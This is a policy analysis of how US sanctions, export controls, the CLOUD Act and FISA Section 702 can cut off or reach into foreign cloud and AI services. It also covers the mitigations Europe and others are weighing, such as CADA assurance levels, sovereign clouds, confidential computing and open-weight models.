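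Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar at Georgetown University, sees General License 14 as a concession to American technology companies. He thinks the government wanted to avoid giving Europeans another reason to stop buying from them. The court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

None of the licences covers people the government has sanctioned individually. An American company can therefore host the court's email, but not an account for Judge Prost. The government can also use the licences to put pressure on member states. The State Department says it may adjust the 180-day licence depending on whether they address American concerns about the court, according to a fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026).

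### A solvent bank without email

Sanctions had already helped to destroy a European company in 2022. Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank with 23,000 private account holders, and Russia's Alfa Bank owned 78 per cent of it. The United States put it under sanctions on 6 April, according to Bob Wessels, a Dutch insolvency scholar.

Microsoft shut down the bank's email about a week later. Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw its cloud services, and another supplier cut the bank's connection to the European payment system, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. Other banks blocked its accounts. A Dutch court declared it bankrupt on 22 April, 16 days after the listing, although it still had enough assets to pay its debts.

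Microsoft cited both American and European sanctions as its reasons for ending the service. Britain had also sanctioned the bank, and the EU had sanctioned its ultimate Russian owners, which limited what European companies could do for it.

The bankruptcy trustees then needed the bank's records, which were on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft refused access, arguing that nobody could force it to risk penalties for breaking sanctions. *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a summary of the case by the Dutch law firm VBK, reports that an Amsterdam judge found no significant risk and gave Microsoft 48 hours to comply, with a penalty of €10 million for each further day, up to €100 million. The firm suggests that Microsoft may have waited for a judgment so that it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities. A local court can make an American provider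 return a customer's data, but this order came too late to save the bank.

In August 2026, the State Department designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian group that hosted websites and email, as a terrorist organisation, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Italy had not designated it. The group lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and an account at an Italian bank, and announced within days that it was closing. OFAC had issued a licence for winding up dealings with the group (*OFAC's Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License (2026)*), which allowed suppliers to continue for a time but did not oblige them to.

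### MBaer and the effect of a proposal

The Swiss bank MBaer collapsed in February 2026, before any American measure took effect. The Treasury acted under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-money-laundering provision, rather than IEEPA. Section 311 does not require a declared emergency. But according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the Treasury must consult other agencies and issue a regulation before it can bar a bank from holding accounts with American banks. This process normally gives the targeted bank time to respond.

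MBaer did not use that time and withdrew its appeal against the loss of its Swiss licence the next day. The Swiss regulator said the American proposal was the reason, according to Willkie (2026). The proposal ended the last chance of survival for a bank that was already in serious trouble. WilmerHale's *FinCEN’s 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer and High-Risk Financial Crime* (2026) reports that the regulator had been pursuing MBaer since 2024 and found that 98 per cent of the assets the bank took in came from high-risk clients.

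A section 311 measure concerns bank accounts, so it could not directly make Amazon or Microsoft drop a customer. An AI company that used MBaer would have had to find another bank, but it could have kept its cloud service.

### Are a model's answers "informational materials"?

The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the president from using IEEPA to prohibit trade in information or "informational materials", directly or indirectly. The exemption covers books, films, news feeds and similar material in any format. It does not cover information that the government controls for certain national security reasons, so it might not protect an AI model's answer that contains sophisticated attack code.

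If the Treasury listed a Moscow newspaper that wanted to keep using an American model, the newspaper could argue that it receives only text, which the exemption protects in any format. In 2020, two federal judges applied the exemption to an online service when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because the restrictions would have interfered with the videos that users exchanged.

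OFAC has a strong reply because it interprets the exemption as covering only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. On this view, the newspaper is commissioning new work, which is a service. The provider also runs the account and supplies the computing power, which could be services even if the answer counts as information.

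The newspaper could respond that the statute itself does not require the material to exist already. A court might agree, but none has decided the question for AI. Legion LegalTech raised the exemption in its suit over the order against Anthropic's models but dropped the case. Until a court rules, a provider that relied on the exemption would risk IEEPA's penalties, so most would probably close the account.

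### Sanctions compared with export controls

| | Sanctions under IEEPA | Export controls under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual target | A named person or organisation | A product, with limits by destination, user or use |
| What American companies must stop | Almost all dealings with the target, including services and payments | Supplying the controlled item without a licence |
| How officials act quickly | Public listing under an existing emergency | Private "is informed" letter to a supplier |
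| Exemption for information | Berman Amendment | Exception for published technology and software |

The difference in targets is not absolute, since BIS's Entity List names companies and sanctions can cover a whole country. In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would close its services to everyone in Venezuela to comply with an executive order, but it obtained a licence within weeks and restored them (Christakis, *When Governments Pull the Plug*, 2025). US sanctions on Russia also prohibit certain cloud services (Harvard Law Review).

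Sanctions and export controls can both take effect the same day. Once an emergency is in force, officials can list a new person without a new signature from the president, and the ban applies immediately. Only a threat that no existing emergency covers requires a new executive order. But OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so export controls are better suited to withdrawing a product without public notice.

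Sanctions give the government a firmer legal basis than export controls for stopping a particular foreign lab from using an American model. The sanctions ban covers services, so the government would not have to show that a chat with the model is an export, which was the weak point of the order against Anthropic. The lab's main objection would be based on the Berman Amendment.

### Whether sanctions have cut off an AI company

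US sanctions already bar at least one AI developer from American services. The Treasury blocked Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in April 2022, and Sberbank released its GigaChat model a year later. American cloud companies therefore could not lawfully have helped train or run GigaChat.

In the best-documented cases, American providers cut off a bank, court officials and a small hosting group, not a frontier AI developer or an AI data centre. The US government has mainly used export controls against Chinese AI developers. In January 2025, for example, it put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts the technology Zhipu can receive but does not forbid Americans to do business with it.

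If the US government sanctioned an AI developer that rented all its chips from Amazon, the developer could lose access to them as quickly as Amsterdam Trade Bank lost its email. Even a developer that owned its chips would lose its American customers, software support and dollar payments.

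## The CLOUD Act and surveillance law: demands for data held abroad

An American prosecutor can make an American cloud company hand over data stored on a server in Frankfurt, but normally needs a judge's warrant to get the contents of files and messages. Separate laws let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person.

### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, federal agents investigating drug trafficking asked a New York court for a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. A magistrate judge found probable cause and issued the warrant under section 2703 of the 1986 Stored Communications Act. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States. The emails were stored only in its Dublin data centre, and Microsoft asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them.

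The court refused and held Microsoft in contempt. In July 2016 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that the warrant provisions were meant mainly to protect users' privacy and that Congress had not intended them to apply abroad.

The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018 but never decided it. On 23 March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a large spending law, and prosecutors soon obtained a new warrant for the same emails. No dispute remained, so the justices ended the case on 17 April (*United States v. Microsoft Corp*, 2018).

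### Possession, custody or control

The CLOUD Act added section 2713, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (govinfo), to title 18 of the US Code. It applies to companies that provide electronic communications, such as email, or that store or process data for customers. They must preserve, back up or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

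The German subsidiary possesses the Frankfurt hospital's patient records. The American parent may also control them, either because it can instruct the subsidiary or because its own engineers can retrieve the records.

American courts define control in different ways. In civil lawsuits, some ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether it could obtain the document in practice. A subsidiary whose systems the parent's engineers cannot enter has a better argument under the practical test. The law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* reports that a paper by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre suggests even a European company might come under the Act just by employing Americans with access to the data.

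The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that the Act gave prosecutors no new authority to acquire data and did not change which companies are under US jurisdiction. In its view, Congress only restored the practice from before the 2016 judgment. This fairly describes the Act's wording, but the judgment had bound federal courts in New York for almost two years, so the Act restored a power that prosecutors there had lost.

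### From application to disclosure

Suppose prosecutors in New York suspect that a researcher at the Frankfurt hospital leaked drug trial results to an American investor. The researcher used the hospital's AI service to summarise the results, and the prosecutors want to see the account. The legal requirements they must meet depend on the type of data, as set out in govinfo's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*.

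| What the prosecutors want | What they need | What a judge must find first |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the provider from deleting data | A request, good for 90 days and renewable for 90 more | Nothing |
| Name, address, connection times and payment details | A subpoena | Nothing |
| Other records about the account, but no contents | A court order | Specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
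| Contents of messages and files | A warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |

The Stored Communications Act still lets prosecutors obtain the contents of some communications with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer. They have rarely used this option since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails. The Act does not distinguish by nationality, so the warrant rule also protects foreign customers, such as a German researcher.

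Before applying, the prosecutors must clear a demand for data held abroad with the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, according to CMS. Under the department's 2017 guidance, they should also approach an organisation directly instead of its cloud provider where they can. In this case they might decide that asking the hospital would alert the researcher.

The judge hears only the prosecutors' side. The warrant has to specify what to search for, so the prosecutors could ask for the researcher's account but not for every account at the hospital. They then send the warrant to the American company, which searches its own systems and delivers the results, so no agent has to enter the data centre in Frankfurt.

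The hospital may never find out about the demand, because a government that uses a warrant does not have to notify the customer, and prosecutors can ask the court to forbid the provider from telling them. The order lasts as long as the court considers appropriate, under the secrecy provision published on govinfo. A federal court in Utah concluded in *In re United States for an Order* that this period can be indefinite. But when prosecutors use a method that requires them to notify the customer themselves, they can delay that notice only 90 days at a time, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California explained.

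A provider can challenge a secrecy order, and Google has taken one such challenge to a federal appeals court on free speech grounds. A provider can also ask a judge to narrow a court order that demands an unusually large amount of data or imposes an undue burden. American law protects providers that comply from lawsuits by the customer, but a provider that loses its challenge and still refuses risks being held in contempt.

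### When foreign law counts

The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific right to object to a demand only if it would make them break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain's agreement came into force in October 2022, and Australia also has one.

If the hospital were in Manchester, the provider would have 14 days to object. It would have to show a reasonable belief that the researcher was neither American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure risked breaking British law. The judge could cancel or narrow the demand only after finding that disclosure would break British law and that the interests of justice favoured changing the demand. The judge would consider, among other factors, the importance of the evidence, the penalties the provider would face in Britain, and whether prosecutors could get the evidence another way. The Act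 doesn't rank these factors, so a provider can hardly predict the result.

While the judge considered the objection, the provider would normally have to keep the data but would not have to hand them over. It could also tell a designated British authority about the demand, even if a secrecy order stopped it from telling the hospital.

The Frankfurt hospital has none of these protections, because neither Germany nor the EU has such an agreement. Its provider could still ask an American judge to weigh German interests under older case law on comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has tested this argument against a CLOUD Act demand.

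The agreements also give foreign police faster access to data held by American companies. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents this as the Act's purpose. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications directly to foreign governments. Under the US-UK agreement, British investigators can send orders directly to an American company instead of waiting, sometimes for months, for help from the US government. A participant in DFRLab's workshops called the agreement heavily used and highly valuable, but less of a solution than its negotiators had expected. One obstacle is that it restricts each country's ability to investigate the other's nationals.

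For EU data, the main conflict is with Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU. The provider also needs an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or another ground that the GDPR accepts. Without either, it could be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for obeying a US warrant, or held in contempt by a US court for refusing.

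An agreement between the EU and the United States could provide the legal ground that Article 48 requires. Talks were well advanced before the change of US administration in 2025, but in May 2026 participants in the DFRLab workshops described them as frozen. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has created the same conflict in reverse. It lets European investigators demand data directly from American providers, even though US law may forbid those providers to disclose it.

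### Two common mistakes about the Act

The CLOUD Act only requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose data. A hospital whose data was demanded would still have its records and its AI service. To shut the service down, the US government would have to use sanctions or export controls. The Act is still often mentioned in discussions of a "kill switch". In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that nobody should have a kill switch over Europe's critical systems, and she singled out the CLOUD Act at the same press conference.

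American officials can use the Act only in a criminal investigation, and they need a judge's approval to obtain the contents of communications. According to CMS, the Act also does not require providers to decrypt data or to keep the ability to do so.

Other countries claim similar powers. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to hand over account data linked to servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud had objected that disclosure would break French law, and has asked a higher court to review the decision. European ownership does not protect data from every foreign court. The US power matters more, however, because American companies have most of the European cloud market.

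### Prompts, logs, training data and weights

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act decades before chatbots, but its wording fits them fairly well. It covers communications that a customer sends to a computing service, and material "created by means of computer processing" of those communications. When a hospital sends a prompt to a model, the prompt is the communication and the model's answer is the result of processing it.

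| Item | Can US prosecutors get it from an American provider? |
|---|---|
| Saved prompts and answers | Yes, normally with a warrant |
| Prompts and answers that the provider deletes at once | No, because a demand for stored data covers only what exists |
| Logs of who connected and when | Yes, with a subpoena or court order |
| Records the hospital uploads for training | Yes, normally with a warrant |
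| The developer's own training data | Yes, with an ordinary subpoena for company documents |
| Weights of a model the hospital has fine-tuned | Probably, with a warrant |

If a hospital uses an American company's model through another American company's cloud service, both companies may log the same prompt. Prosecutors could demand it from either one. A hospital that wants to avoid leaving records has to check how long both companies keep their logs, including those they use to detect abuse.

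The hospital's contract with the developer can also affect the legal protection. The section's rules for computing services cover contents that the provider holds solely to store or process them for the customer. If the hospital lets the developer use its prompts to improve future models, prosecutors could argue that the developer also holds them for its own purposes, so the warrant requirement for such services does not apply. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument, but a contract that forbids this use would remove the basis for it.

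Training data fall under different rules depending on who owns them. Patient records that a hospital uploads to a cloud folder are a customer's files, and the CLOUD Act applies to them. Text that a developer gathered to train its own model is part of its business records, which American courts could demand long before the CLOUD Act passed in 2018.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, here the hospital's records. The resulting weights are arguably material that the provider created by processing what the hospital sent. Prosecutors would still need to show why the weights, which are billions of numbers, were likely to contain evidence of a crime. They might manage this if they suspected the hospital of training on stolen research, since models can memorise parts of their training data. It would be harder in an ordinary fraud case. A successful demand would give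 the government only a copy of the weights, and the hospital could keep using its model.

### What encryption can protect

If a hospital encrypts its archived records and keeps the only key, a warrant to its cloud provider yields only encrypted files. "Customer-managed" keys do not always offer this protection, because some services let the customer create a key but store it in the provider's system, where the provider can use it. The hospital is better protected if it keeps the key on separate equipment. Even then, the provider can usually see who connected, when, and how much data they transferred.

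Prompts are harder to protect because an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted text. The provider's computer has to decrypt a prompt to process it. While it does so, the readable prompt is in the machine's memory, where someone with enough control over the machine could copy it. Cryptographers have invented ways to compute on data while it stays encrypted, but these methods are far too slow for large models.

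Confidential computing uses the hardware to close this gap. Recent AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can process data in a protected area that the data centre's operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the hospital's software requests proof of which program is running there. The hardware returns a fingerprint of the program, signed with a secret key built into the chip. If the fingerprint matches a program the hospital trusts, its software encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it, then sends it. The answer comes back encrypted too.

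A provider ordered to hand over prompts would then have no readable copies outside the protected area. If the government made the provider install a program that copied prompts, the fingerprint would change and the hospital's software would not connect.

This protection depends on the approved program not saving readable logs. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware, and the hospital must also trust the chip's designer, which is usually American. Chavez judges that confidential computing is closing the gap for running models but is not yet a complete solution, especially for large-scale training.

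### Section 702: surveillance without individual warrants

Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not require suspicion of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the government can send providers secret directives to assist once a special court has approved the year's procedures for choosing targets and handling the information collected.

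Agencies choose targets by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to US foreign affairs, so a target need not be a spy or a terrorist. A German health official negotiating drug prices with Washington might qualify. A hospital nurse probably would not, but agencies would still collect any messages the nurse exchanged with a target.

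Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already covered companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which describes most AI services. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could do so. It exempted homes, hotels and similar public accommodation, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centres. An American company that only maintains servers for others may therefore have to assist with surveillance, even if it does not deal with the people whose messages the servers carry.

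It is less clear whether a Section 702 directive can make an American company retrieve data stored only in Frankfurt. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as collection from communications systems inside the United States, and it has no provision like section 2713 covering data held abroad. A European customer whose prompts pass through American servers is more clearly exposed to this collection.

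### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the law keeps its latest yearly certifications valid until March 2027. The special court had approved them on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. Providers must still obey existing directives, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes that the same court upheld this kind of arrangement in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired.

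In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* But he wanted Congress to renew the law soon, in case internet companies began refusing to comply. The House had passed a renewal until April 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 on 5 June against taking it up.

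Supporters now hope to attach a renewal to the yearly defence bill. In early December, some lawmakers feared that the bill itself would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden and others want any renewal to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications, Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The requirement would not cover searches for a German user's communications.

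If Congress does not act by 17 March 2027, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect many foreigners who are now easy to target, but that protection might not last. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), so it has a strong reason to look for a substitute.

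### Two executive orders

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets US intelligence agencies tap foreign networks without a company's help, but it does not let them compel a company to cooperate. European providers are therefore exposed to this surveillance too. Encryption helps, because an agency that copies traffic from a cable gets only scrambled data unless it can break the encryption or steal the keys.

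Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, allows US agencies to collect signals intelligence only where it is necessary for an approved purpose and proportionate to it. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through a national data protection authority. A review court in the US executive branch can order a remedy, but it will not tell the person whether any surveillance took place. The order does not apply to demands for data in criminal investigations under the CLOUD Act.

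These safeguards are the basis of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which many European organisations send personal data to the United States. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in 2025, and an appeal was pending in July 2026. Any president can repeal the order without congressional approval. The framework also depends on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' privacy promises. After the US Supreme Court strengthened the president's power to remove FTC members, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to examine the effect.

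### Rare disclosures, or hidden ones

CMS argues that Europeans exaggerate the danger from the CLOUD Act, and providers' figures support this view. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 requests from law enforcement worldwide for the data of enterprise cloud customers. It gave American authorities content belonging to five non-American enterprises that stored their data outside the United States, none of them in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. Amazon reported in 2025 that, since it began counting in 2020, it had given American authorities no content that enterprise or government customers of its cloud service stored outside the United States.

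Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025, however, lists one disclosure of a European enterprise customer's content. One case in six months is still very few for a company with so many European customers.

Critics reply that secrecy hides the true number, but this objection is fairly weak for criminal demands. Chavez notes that the reports count sealed orders without describing them, so a large number of demands should show up in the totals. The figures have other gaps, however. Amazon's count of zero excludes European customers' data stored in the United States. Enterprise figures also leave out consumer accounts, such as a doctor's private chatbot account. Demands sent directly to a model developer would not appear in a cloud company's report either.

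Secrecy is a much stronger objection for intelligence demands. US law lets companies publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, and after a delay. Their reports exclude collection under Executive Order 12333 because the provider takes no part in it. The official estimate of almost 350,000 targets under Section 702 shows that surveillance is on a far larger scale than criminal demands for enterprise data, but not how many targets used a European organisation's account or an AI service.

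The numbers are also low partly because the Justice Department prefers to ask the customer first. That preference is a policy, which a later attorney general could change without a new law. A judge would still have to approve each warrant for contents, but the judge's task is to check the evidence of a crime, and no rule limits how many warrants prosecutors may seek for data in Europe.

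## How other countries and companies can limit US reach

A country can ensure that the companies running its AI services are not subject to US orders, but it can hardly avoid relying on American chip technology. Most measures that governments and companies have tried or proposed therefore weaken one US power and leave another intact.

### European ownership

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would make public contracts for cloud services depend partly on who controls the provider. It is unrelated to the American CLOUD Act.

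The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) has four "assurance levels". Public bodies would have to buy at level 1 or higher, and EU countries would decide which activities are important enough to public order to require a higher level. *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists the criteria, and *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) reports how much public purchasing the Commission expects at each level.

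| Level | Main requirements, on top of the level below | Expected share | Providers under American control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, servers and customer data in the EU | About 70% | Can qualify |
| 2 | Staff in the EU, and safeguards against foreign data access, disruption and sanctions | About 20% | Can apply, but may fail |
| 3 | No foreign control, and staff who are EU citizens | Under 10% | Excluded unless the Commission approves their country |
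| 4 | No foreign control over the software | About 1% | Excluded |

Level 3 formally excludes American-controlled providers, but many could fail at level 2. To pass level 2, a provider with a foreign parent must show that the parent's government cannot obtain customer data, interrupt the service or make the provider apply that government's sanctions. An American company can hardly prove this while IEEPA and the CLOUD Act are in force. Mondaq reports that the industry regards level 2 as the real turning point. If auditors apply the criteria strictly, American providers would lose about 30 per cent of public business rather than 10 per cent.

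One of CADA's two exceptions lets a public body use a provider below the required level if no adequate alternative exists. Propp uses a French example to show how much this could allow. In 2023, France's data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft could run the national store of health data, though France has since decided to move it to a French provider.

The Commission could also approve a foreign country for level 3. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) requires that country to have "no measures in place" to make a provider disrupt its service or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States has sanctions and export controls, so it would not qualify under the present wording.

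Under the Commission's text, Germany would choose the level for a public hospital in Frankfurt. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators want a common list instead, with critical healthcare information at level 3, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. They would also make private companies in critical sectors assess their own cloud services. Parliament is provisionally due to vote in April 2027, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). National governments must also agree, and the proposal allows a year between entry into force and application, so the rules are unlikely to apply before 2028.

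The Commission's main argument is that a foreign-controlled provider must obey foreign law regardless of its contracts. Chavez replies that changing the owner does little, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models. His point about chips is consistent with CADA's criteria, which exclude hardware, so a French company could reach level 4 with a data centre full of Nvidia chips.

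However, losing some of these inputs would stop a service faster than losing others. An order to an American provider can end a service the same day. Software without security updates becomes risky over weeks or months, and chips already installed can run for years. European ownership therefore removes the fastest way to cut off a service and gives customers time to respond to the others. Chavez is right that it does not end the dependence, but he gives too little weight to this extra time. A hospital that used a closed American model through a French cloud would not have that time, because the developer could still withdraw the model at once.

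European ownership protects data less, because the CLOUD Act can also cover European companies that do enough business in the US, and intelligence agencies can collect data abroad without going through a provider. Propp notes that OVHcloud publicly acknowledges complying with the Act.

The law firm CMS warns that separate servers, staff and management would act as a hidden tariff, which providers would pass on to customers. The rules would also exclude companies from friendly countries. techUK, which represents British technology companies and so has an interest in the outcome, estimates that losing levels 3 and 4 would cost the British economy about £20 billion over five years.

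The reserved market may still be too small to create strong European rivals. OVHcloud has estimated that European providers need 15 per cent of public-sector purchasing to reach a competitive size, but the Commission expects only about 10 per cent to be at levels 3 and 4. So far, purchases are much smaller. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*. That is at most €30 million a year, or 0.05 per cent of the European cloud market in 2024.

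Governments can also stop American companies from buying local providers. The Dutch government has blocked Kyndryl's takeover of the Dutch cloud provider Solvinity, citing the CLOUD Act.

### What a sovereign cloud does when an order arrives

American cloud companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", which separate European operations from the rest of the company. Amazon's version opened in Germany in January 2026 and belongs to German companies that Amazon set up for the purpose, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of its cloud division, AWS. AWS says the service could run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. The Stack reports that some employees living in the EU have independent access to a copy of the source code.

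Microsoft has put its European data centres under a board of only European nationals. It has also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it has to suspend services. Google offers clouds run by local partners and an "air-gapped" version with no outside connection.

If the US Treasury sanctioned a German ministry that uses Amazon's sovereign cloud, Amazon's American parent would have to stop dealing with the ministry, whatever the contract said. Its German subsidiaries would have an argument for continuing, because most US sanctions programmes do not directly bind separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. Their staff might also be able to keep the machines running without American help.

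That argument may not keep the service running. The owner of a German limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions, so a parent company that feared penalties could tell them to stop. The Treasury could also write the ban to cover subsidiaries, as it has for Iran.

Software would be the next problem. According to AWS's *Design approach*, global teams still develop the services that the European staff operate. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers have asked whether the system depends on licences or updates that someone outside the EU could revoke. With a copy of the code, European engineers could fix security flaws themselves, but they would need enough people who understand the code, and the service would gradually become outdated.

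A copy of the code gives less protection against an export control. American source code generally remains subject to the EAR in Switzerland, so BIS could require a licence before Microsoft's partners used it. If they kept their customers online without one, they would risk their own access to American technology.

The wording of Microsoft's promise also leaves out sanctions and "is informed" letters, which take effect without a court. Its president, Brad Smith, described the arrangements as a precaution in case "Microsoft were ever required by a court to suspend services", as The Stack quotes him. Microsoft has separately promised to sue over any government order to stop its European cloud services, but Directions on Microsoft (2025) points out that this depends on the American courts. The service could be down for months while they decide.

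None of these arrangements guarantees access to another company's closed model. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, they disappeared from the American clouds that sold them. An isolated cloud could keep running a model after such an order only if it already held the model's weights and its operator were willing to defy the order.

Clouds run by European partners offer better protection. Bleu in France and Delos in Germany operate Microsoft's technology, while S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales, works with Google. An order to Google could stop updates to S3NS but would not directly force S3NS to switch off its servers. According to Mondaq, such ventures are the realistic way for American technology to reach CADA's level 3.

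Clifford Chance's *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026) argues that customers should ask which controls they have rather than which country a service comes from. This is good advice when the controls include an independent operator or encryption keys that only the customer holds. Chavez concludes that in a cloud an American company still owns, these controls can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent it.

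Sovereign clouds also leave the CLOUD Act in force, so customer-held keys remain the main protection for data.

### Open-weight models on local hardware

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no provider that the US government could order to cut off its access or hand over its prompts. The hospital still needs chips, so BIS could restrict its next purchase. American intelligence agencies could also try to break into its network.

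An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes of weights would take at least 19 chips, more than two standard eight-chip servers hold. Processing many patients' records at once takes more memory. A single hospital would probably choose a weaker model, while a national health service could spread the cost of a large cluster over many hospitals.

The hospital can use an open model as a fallback, a few months behind frontier models, but it has to prepare before a cut-off. Buying the servers, testing the model on its own records and connecting it to its software could take longer than the 18 days that the June order lasted.

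Users of open models also depend on developers to keep publishing new ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Alibaba has already kept its latest flagship closed. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the hospital could keep using its current model, but that model would fall further behind each month.

### China's separate supply chain

China has gone furthest in building AI services that American officials cannot command. A manufacturer in Hangzhou can use Alibaba's model on Alibaba's cloud without needing an American company to approve the account or keep the service running. US sanctions could cut Alibaba off from American suppliers and dollar payments, but they could not shut down its servers in China. American courts could still demand data through any business Alibaba has in the United States.

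In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips Nvidia designed for China, and Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

US supply controls still affect almost every part of China's AI chip production. Chinese chip factories use American machines that need spare parts and service, and since October 2022 the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have required Americans to get a licence before supporting the most advanced factories. Huawei still needs foreign memory and produces far less than Nvidia, so relying on domestic chips leaves China with a severe shortage of computing power.

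Other countries could buy Chinese services to avoid orders from US authorities, but Huawei has few chips to spare, and BIS has warned that using those chips may break US law. Switching would also replace the US government's power over them with that of the Chinese government, whose 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

### What foreign suppliers could withhold

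The American AI industry depends on foreign companies too, which gives their governments some means of retaliation.

| Country | What American AI needs from it | What it would risk by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes most American-designed AI chips | American military support and TSMC's biggest customers |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML's American parts and much of its business |
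| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory | American military support and equipment for their factories in China |
| China | Chinese companies refine about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths | Export income and its dominant position, as buyers develop other sources |

Taiwan could do the most damage to American computing power but is the least likely to try, because it relies on the United States for weapons and for help against a Chinese attack. If TSMC stopped supplying Nvidia, American computing power would almost stop growing. Taiwan has tried such pressure on a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there, then suspended them within days.

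ASML gives the Netherlands a strong position because every leading chipmaker needs its machines. Refusing to sell them to TSMC would hurt TSMC's European customers as well as its American ones, and the US government could block exports of the machines' light sources, which ASML makes in San Diego. The Dutch government could more credibly refuse to adopt new US controls. The US has negotiated with it for years over sales to China, although the foreign direct product rule lets the US act alone if talks fail.

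South Korea's position is similar. The American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, but not enough to replace SK Hynix and Samsung. Both Korean companies have large factories in China that use American equipment. In 2025 BIS replaced their standing permission to bring in more of it with yearly approvals, so Washington could respond to any Korean threat by refusing an approval.

EU countries could respond together under the Anti-Coercion Instrument. This law, in force since December 2023, lets them restrict trade, services and public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policy. A finding of coercion needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The process can take months, and an American cut-off could do most of its damage before it is complete.

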